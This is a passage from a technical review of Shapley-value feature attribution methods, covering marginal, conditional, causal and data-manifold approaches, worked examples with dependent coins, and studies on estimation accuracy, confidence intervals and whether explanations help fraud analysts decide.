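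Their method, DAG-SHAP, therefore makes the edges of the causal graph the players, including an edge from each feature to the model's output. Intervening on an edge fixes the value that one feature passes to one destination and leaves that feature's other edges unchanged. The method still restricts the orderings, but it orders edges instead of features, and the edges into a feature must come before the edges out of it. A feature's score is the sum of its outgoing edges' scores.

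For Model A with X1 → X2, the edge from X1 to the output has a score of 5/3 and the edge from X1 to X2 has a score of −5/3. Both effects are false and arise when the model receives X1 = 1 directly while X2 still follows a random X1. They cancel when added, so the feature scores are the correct (0, 0, 0.5), but the individual edge scores are still misleading.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods on one simulated dataset and two real ones, on census income and wages. The table gives the average error for neural networks.

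| Method | Simulated | Census | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Causal, all orderings | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

These errors measure the distance from a benchmark that closely resembles DAG-SHAP. Sun and colleagues built it by splitting features into copies with one outgoing edge each, computing asymmetric causal values for the copies and adding up those values. When every feature has only one outgoing edge, scoring features is equivalent to scoring edges. The results therefore show that the other methods measure something different, but not that they are wrong.

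Edge intervention also keeps the hidden influence in Model B. With X2 → X1, that edge always joins before the edge from X1 to the output. X1 already has its true value when the second edge joins, so the scores are again (0, 1/6, 1/3).

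## Keeping every coalition and filling in absent features realistically

Causal Shapley values keep every coalition and change only how absent features get their values. Many of the methods for avoiding impossible inputs do the same without a causal graph. They leave the Shapley formula unchanged and try to fill in values that are consistent with the present features.

The conditional value function is the obvious way to fill in absent features realistically. It needs cases that match the explained one on the present features. The three-coin example has plenty of these, but a bank's data may contain no other 35-year-old with the same income and past loans, so we would have to estimate the other features of such applicants.

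### Estimating conditional values

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, changed only the step of KernelSHAP that fills in absent features. They offer four ways to draw values for those features.

The first assumes that all the features follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The absent features given the present ones are then Gaussian too, with

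mean = μ_rest + Σ_rest,S Σ_S⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S),

where μ holds the average of each feature and Σ their covariances. The second, a Gaussian copula, keeps each feature's own distribution and assumes only that the dependence between features is of the Gaussian kind. The third makes no such assumption and favours training cases that resemble x on the present features. If D is the distance between x and training case k, measured on S alone, the case gets the weight

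w_k = exp( −D² / 2σ² ),

and v(S) is the weighted average of f(x on S, case k elsewhere). The fourth method uses these weights when at most three features are present and one of the Gaussian methods otherwise, because close matches become scarce as the number of present features grows.

The third method still splices two cases together, joining the present features of x to a donor's values for the absent features, but it picks a donor similar to x. The parameter σ controls how similar the donor must be. As σ grows, every donor counts equally and the method turns back into ordinary KernelSHAP. The Gaussian method has a different weakness. A Gaussian distribution has no hard limits, so the method may generate a lowest bank balance that is above the same person's highest.

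Aas and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data, where they could compute the true conditional scores. With ten skewed, heavy-tailed features and a tree-based model, the average error per score was 1.182 for KernelSHAP and 0.199 for the best combined method. TreeSHAP, a version for tree models that should account for some dependence, had almost the same error as KernelSHAP, at 1.181. They then explained predictions of mortgage default based on 28 features of people's bank accounts. For one customer, the score for how much the credit balance fluctuated had opposite signs under KernelSHAP and the combined method.

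The simulations show that marginal scores approximate conditional scores poorly. They can't show that conditional scores are the right target, because they measure error against those scores.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, wanted something that would also work for images. (Christopher Frye had earlier led the work on asymmetric Shapley values.) One of their two methods is generative. It learns to compress each case into a few hidden numbers and to rebuild the case from them, and a second network learns to guess the hidden numbers from the present features alone. The other method skips the fill-in values. It trains a surrogate model g that sees only the present features and tries to predict the original model's output, minimising

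the average of [ f(x) − g(x_S) ]² over cases x and coalitions S.

This works because the conditional average has the smallest expected squared error of any prediction based on x_S, so a perfectly trained surrogate outputs v(S) directly.

The same squared error measures how good any estimate of v is, even when nobody knows the true values. The error usually can't reach zero, because the present features rarely determine the prediction.

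| Data | Marginal | Generative | Surrogate | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

The surrogate was more accurate on all four datasets and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations. But each new model needs a new surrogate, whereas the generative method learns about the data once and can then help explain any model trained on them.

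Yeh and colleagues object that the generative method can change the present features as well as the absent ones, because it rebuilds the whole case. They also prove that the surrogate g with the lowest possible error on the training data averages over the training cases that match x exactly on S. If no other training case shares any of x's values, as often happens with continuous measurements, x is the only match for every coalition except the empty one, and every feature gets the same score whatever the model does. A surrogate that fits the training data less closely can avoid this problem, but its scores then depend on how its designers constrained it.

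A surrogate can also be tampered with. In the census experiment described earlier, Yeh and colleagues shrank the surrogate's score for sex by retraining it, and the surrogate's error on held-out data barely changed, from 0.0278 to 0.0277. An inspector who receives explanations from a company's own surrogate would have to check the surrogate as carefully as the model.

### Averaging over observed cases

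Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, avoid made-up inputs altogether. For each feature, the user decides which people count as similar to the person being explained, for instance anyone within two years of the same age. A coalition S then picks out a cohort, the people who are similar on every feature in S, and

v(S) = the average of f over that cohort − the average of f over everyone.

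The empty coalition's cohort is the whole dataset, and each feature added to the coalition narrows it. A feature scores highly if narrowing the cohort by that feature changes the average prediction a lot. The method uses only predictions for real people, so it needs a record of those predictions but not access to the model.

If "similar" means "equal", these are conditional scores computed from the observed data, and they have the same problem with unique values. Wider bands fix that, but the scores then add up to the final cohort's average prediction minus the overall average, and the cohort's average may differ from the person's own prediction. The width of the bands also affects each feature's score. If an analyst defines similar ages so loosely that everybody qualifies, adding age never changes the cohort, and age scores zero however heavily the model relies on it.

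Mase and colleagues consider it an advantage that the method can score a variable the model never received. Suppose a lender's model uses postcodes but not race. An auditor who knows the applicants' race can add it to the data afterwards and see whether it narrows the range of predictions. A marginal score for race would always be zero because the model doesn't take race as an input.

### Limiting or weighting inputs by data density

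ManifoldShap, from Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, starts from the marginal or causal fill-in values and throws away those that take the input outside a region Z of realistic data:

v(S) = the average of f(X) after an intervention sets the features in S to their values in x, counting only inputs in Z.

A classifier trained to recognise realistic inputs can approximate Z. One can also define Z as all inputs whose probability density exceeds ε, or as the smallest region that holds, say, 99.9% of the data. If two models differ by at most δ inside Z, their values v(S) are guaranteed to differ by at most δ, however much the models differ outside Z.

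Joint-baseline Shapley, the proposal of Yeh and colleagues, weights inputs by their density instead of excluding them. With b as a fixed baseline case that supplies the absent features,

v(S) = f(x on S, b elsewhere) × p(x on S, b elsewhere),

where p is the density of the data. A random version averages this over many baselines. Changing the model where p is tiny changes v very little, and Yeh and colleagues prove that no other value function meets their list of axioms. One axiom makes v linear in the density as well as in the model, though, and another makes the scores add up to a difference in f × p. Anyone who wants an explanation of f has little reason to grant them.

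Taufiq and colleagues show that the product of the model and the density can depend on different features than the model does. Their example has two independent standard Gaussian features and the model f = exp(x₁²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels the model, so the product depends only on x₂. The random joint-baseline score of x₁ is therefore zero for every case, although x₁ is the only feature the model uses.

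Yeh and colleagues' tests on photographs fit this. They deleted the top-ranked pixels and measured how fast the output fell, where a lower area under the curve is better. Joint-baseline scores did best when judged by f × p, at 0.207 against 0.27 for a plain fixed baseline, but did worse when judged by f alone, at 0.549 against 0.504. Their method took 74 seconds to train, compared with 2,976 for a surrogate.

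### Both tests on the three coins

The table applies each method to the running example. For ManifoldShap, Z contains exactly the inputs that can occur, and the fill-in values are marginal. The joint-baseline scores use random baselines drawn from the data and are multiplied by 4 because every possible input has probability 1/4.

| Method | Scores, Model A | Scores, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (2.5, −2.5, 0.5) | (1/4, 0, 1/4) |
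| Conditional | (0, 0, 0.5) | (1/12, 1/12, 1/3) |
| Cohort, exact matches | (0, 0, 0.5) | (1/12, 1/12, 1/3) |
| ManifoldShap | (0, 0, 0.5) | (1/12, 1/12, 1/3) |
| Random joint baseline | (1/24, 1/24, 5/12) | (1/8, 1/8, 1/4) |

The first three alternatives to the marginal method pass the test on Model A. None of them evaluates the model on an impossible pair, so the planted 10 never enters the calculation. Unlike group scores, they also give each coin its own number.

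The joint baseline also removes the 10, but it explains Model A incorrectly. It gives an impossible input a value of zero, as if the model had output 0 there. X1 and X2 then receive credit for keeping the input possible, although on real data the model's output depends only on X3.

On Model B, every alternative credits X2, a copy of X1 that the model never uses. This may be surprising for ManifoldShap, which starts from interventions precisely to avoid crediting unused features. But ManifoldShap also excludes inputs where the coins don't match, so setting X2 to 1 forces X1 to be 1 too, which has the same effect here as conditioning on X2.

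When the dependence is strong but not exact, ManifoldShap's result depends on the threshold. Suppose the first two coins agree 90% of the time and the input being explained is again (1, 1, 0). Each input where those two coins differ then has a probability of 0.025, and each input where they agree has a probability of 0.225.

| Method | Scores, Model B |
|---|---|
| Marginal, or ManifoldShap with ε below 0.025 | (0.25, 0, 0.25) |
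| Conditional | (0.117, 0.067, 0.317) |
| ManifoldShap with ε from 0.025 to just under 0.225 | (0.083, 0.083, 0.333) |

With the higher threshold, ManifoldShap treats a 90% match as a perfect one and credits the copy even more than the conditional method does. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller Z protects more against odd behaviour off the manifold but gives a less faithful account of what the model uses.

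Their own simulation shows a milder version, using two Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that outputs the first. ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature first in 4% of cases, the random joint baseline in about 20%, and the conditional method in more than 30%. The last figure follows from the conditional scores, which are ρx₂/2 for the unused feature and x₁ − ρx₂/2 for the other. The unused feature's score is larger in magnitude whenever x₁ lies between 0 and ρx₂. For Gaussian features, this happens with probability arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 32% at ρ = 0.85 and approaches a half as ρ approaches 1.

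Taufiq and colleagues then changed the model outside the region containing 99.9% of the data. Marginal scores now ranked the wrong feature first in more than half the cases, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap. ManifoldShap looks like a reasonable compromise when dependence is moderate and the model might behave badly outside that region, but it can't be one when features duplicate each other.

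### What an explanation should report

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal method is correct and that trying to improve it by conditioning is a mistake. (Blöbaum and Minorics later worked on ManifoldShap.) The paper's first premise is that an attribution explains a piece of software, whose inputs cause its output regardless of what causes what in the outside world.

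The second premise distinguishes a person's age from the number in the model's age column. We can change that number and leave the other columns alone, even though a person's age can't change without much else changing too. To measure the number's effect, we should therefore use the marginal value function, which sets the number and lets the remaining inputs vary as they usually do. Conditioning would instead let the other columns shift along with age, so the score for age would include their effects.

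The third premise is that a feature the model doesn't use should score zero. Janzing and colleagues illustrate it with two identical coins and a model that outputs the first. When both coins show 1, the conditional scores are 1/4 each, so half the credit goes to the second coin, which the model doesn't use. They credit Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi with raising this problem earlier. The result doesn't violate the null player axiom, because that axiom covers only features that never change v, and under conditioning the second coin does change it.

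Frye and colleagues dispute the second premise. They argue that typing in arbitrary numbers isn't a fair experiment, because training didn't fit the model to such inputs and its outputs there are an accident of the training run. On this view, splicing doesn't reliably reveal even what the formula does.

They support this with a simulation of outlier detection. Each of 20 features is a noisy reading of one hidden bit. The outliers are the 1% of cases in which the first five features read the opposite bit. The detector found every outlier, so a good explanation of one should give the five highest scores to those five features. Marginal scores failed to do so in a quarter of cases when the noise was lowest and in two thirds when it was highest. Conditional scores failed far less often. The marginal method often combined features that read 0 with features that read 1, which created new outliers.

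This is stronger evidence than the simulations by Aas and colleagues, because the correct answer doesn't come from the conditional formula. But it does come from how the data arose, so a defender of marginal scores could say that the detector does react to all those mismatches.

Researchers also disagree about how to explain models that make the same predictions on real data. If one feature is an exact function of the others, a developer can substitute that function into the model and remove the feature from the formula without changing those predictions. Frye and colleagues did something similar with census data, penalising a network whenever changing a person's sex changed its output. The new network gave the same answers as the old one on 98.5% of the data. Its marginal score for sex was zero, while the conditional score hardly changed. They conclude that marginal scores can hide a bias.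 Janzing and colleagues would presumably answer that the network no longer uses the sex column, so zero is the correct score, and that any remaining bias comes in through marital status, occupation and other features.

It is reasonable to require that a feature the model ignores gets a score of zero, and that models which agree on all real data get the same scores, but these requirements conflict. Suppose two coins always land the same way, and one model outputs the first coin while another outputs the second. The models agree on all real data, so they must get the same scores. Each coin is ignored by one of the models, so both scores must be zero. But when both coins show 1, the scores have to add up to 0.5. Any method that explains the full prediction must therefore give up one requirement, and ManifoldShap gives up the zero score for ignored features. Group scores avoid the conflict only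 by not scoring the two coins separately.

According to Aas and colleagues, Hugh Chen and three co-authors concluded in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither kind of score is better in general and that the choice depends on the application. That seems right, but it helps only a reader who knows which question the explanation is supposed to answer.

### Three senses of influence

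Part of the trouble is that "this feature influenced the prediction" can mean at least three things.

It can mean that the model reads the feature, so changing the feature's value while holding the others fixed can change the output. Marginal scores address this sense. Model B reads X1 and X3.

It can also mean that the feature carries information about the prediction. X2 does, since anyone who knows X2 knows X1. Frye and colleagues checked this reading on survey data about drug use. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results matched the conditional scores of a single forest trained on all ten, while the marginal scores differed. So conditional scores are a decent guide to which features help predict the outcome, at least when the model is good.

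In the third sense, the feature causes the real-world outcome that the model predicts. Suppose a model predicts lung cancer from stained fingers, and the data also record smoking, which the model doesn't use. Smoking carries information about the prediction because it is correlated with stained fingers. Of the two, only smoking causes cancer, but neither kind of score shows this. When Janzing and colleagues call marginal scores causal, they mean that the scores reflect what causes the model's output. A high score for stained fingers is therefore correct in their sense, but it doesn't imply that removing the stains would prevent cancer.

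Conditioning can even credit a feature that, on its own, is unrelated to the prediction. Suppose two switches, Z1 and Z2, are each up or down at random, and a light, Z3, is on when exactly one of them is up. A model outputs Z1. When both switches are up and the light is off, the conditional scores are 1/3 for Z1 and 1/12 each for Z2 and Z3. Z2 has no effect on Z1 and, on its own, gives no information about it. It becomes informative only once we also know the state of the light, because the light is a common effect of both switches. The marginal scores are (1/2, 0, 0), and the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues would be the same, because changing Z2 or Z3 doesn't change Z1.

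The 1/12 does not show that Z2 matters in the world, and adding more columns makes such misleading attributions more likely. In medical data, for example, many unrelated illnesses can put a person in hospital, so an explanation that conditions on being in hospital can make those illnesses statistically dependent.

### Faster estimates and confidence intervals

The practical obstacle to using conditional scores has been computing time. The most accurate approach is usually to train a separate regression for each coalition, and 14 features have 16,384 coalitions. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, replaced the separate training runs with TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. It can make predictions for a new table without further training.

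The next table gives the squared error described earlier for marginal values, the best method without TabPFN, and the best version of TabPFN. The errors can be compared only within a row.

| Data | Features | Marginal | Best without TabPFN | Best TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, numerical features | 7 | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
| Abalone, all features | 8 | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
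| Wine | 11 | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Census income | 14 | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

On the full abalone data, TabPFN took about 4 minutes and the best earlier method nearly 12 hours, although TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the older method on an ordinary processor. The measurements of a shellfish's size and weight are so closely related that filling them in separately, as marginal values do, multiplied the error by more than seven.

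Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as slightly worse than tree-based methods on the last two datasets. That description fits census income but understates the gap for wine, where TabPFN's error was almost twice that of random forests and some versions did no better than ignoring dependence. The wine model was itself a random forest, whose output changes in jumps, and TabPFN seems to handle such jumps less well. TabPFN can also be slow. Explaining predictions for 162 people in the census data with its slower setting still took about three days.

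Estimates also need error bars. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, supplies them for importance across a whole dataset. The value of a coalition is minus the average squared gap between the prediction and its conditional average,

V(S) = − the average of [ f(X) − v(S) ]²,

and a feature's importance is its Shapley value in this game. With only a few random fill-ins, the estimate of each squared gap comes out too large, because chance errors in v(S) get squared along with the real gap. Gnasso splits the fill-ins into two halves, computes the gap separately from each half, and multiplies the two gaps together. The chance errors in the halves are independent, so on average they cancel.

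In 100 simulated datasets of 500 cases each, intervals meant to contain the true importance 95% of the time did so between 91% and 96% of the time, depending on the feature. A test with 100 repetitions can't establish much closer agreement than that. But the five features were independent, which is the one situation where conditional and marginal values agree, so the test is weak evidence about dependent features. Gnasso also proves that if the assumed form of dependence is wrong, the interval centres on the wrong value, with an error of at most a constant times the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and assumed dependence. The intervals also don't account for the risk of choosing a score that answers the wrong question. Gnasso says that marginal and conditional scores measure different things and that neither is always preferable.

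### Whether analysts decide better

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make better decisions when they see explanations that use realistic fill-in values. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews across five datasets, including credit, maternal health and real financial transactions. Each review showed the model's risk score, either alone or with one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation, in an otherwise identical display.

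The table compares three of the eight with showing no explanation. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. Accuracy is measured by the odds of a correct decision, and confidence by the odds of reporting a higher level.

| Explanation | Accuracy, odds ratio | Confidence, odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Absent features set to their mean | 1.05 | 1.49 |

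Conditional explanations made the participants more confident but no more accurate, and none of the eight kinds of explanation reliably improved accuracy. The estimates are rough, however. The standard error for the conditional method's accuracy is 0.19, so the method could have moderately helped or harmed accuracy.

Realistic inputs don't seem to explain the higher confidence, because setting absent features to their mean, which ignores dependence, had nearly the same effect. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that people were less confident when an explanation concentrated on a few features. The conditional explanations were the least concentrated of the eight, as expected of a method that shares credit among related features. Perhaps people find a long list of contributing reasons more reassuring.

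The participants saw approximate scores, predicted by a network that the researchers trained to produce explanations within milliseconds. The network's top feature matched that of a slower, more careful calculation 63% of the time for conditional scores and 80% for marginal ones. A more accurate conditional method might have helped participants more. Reviewing a transaction also differs from inspecting a model for a forbidden input or a planted quirk, where the choice between marginal and conditional scores can determine what the inspector finds.
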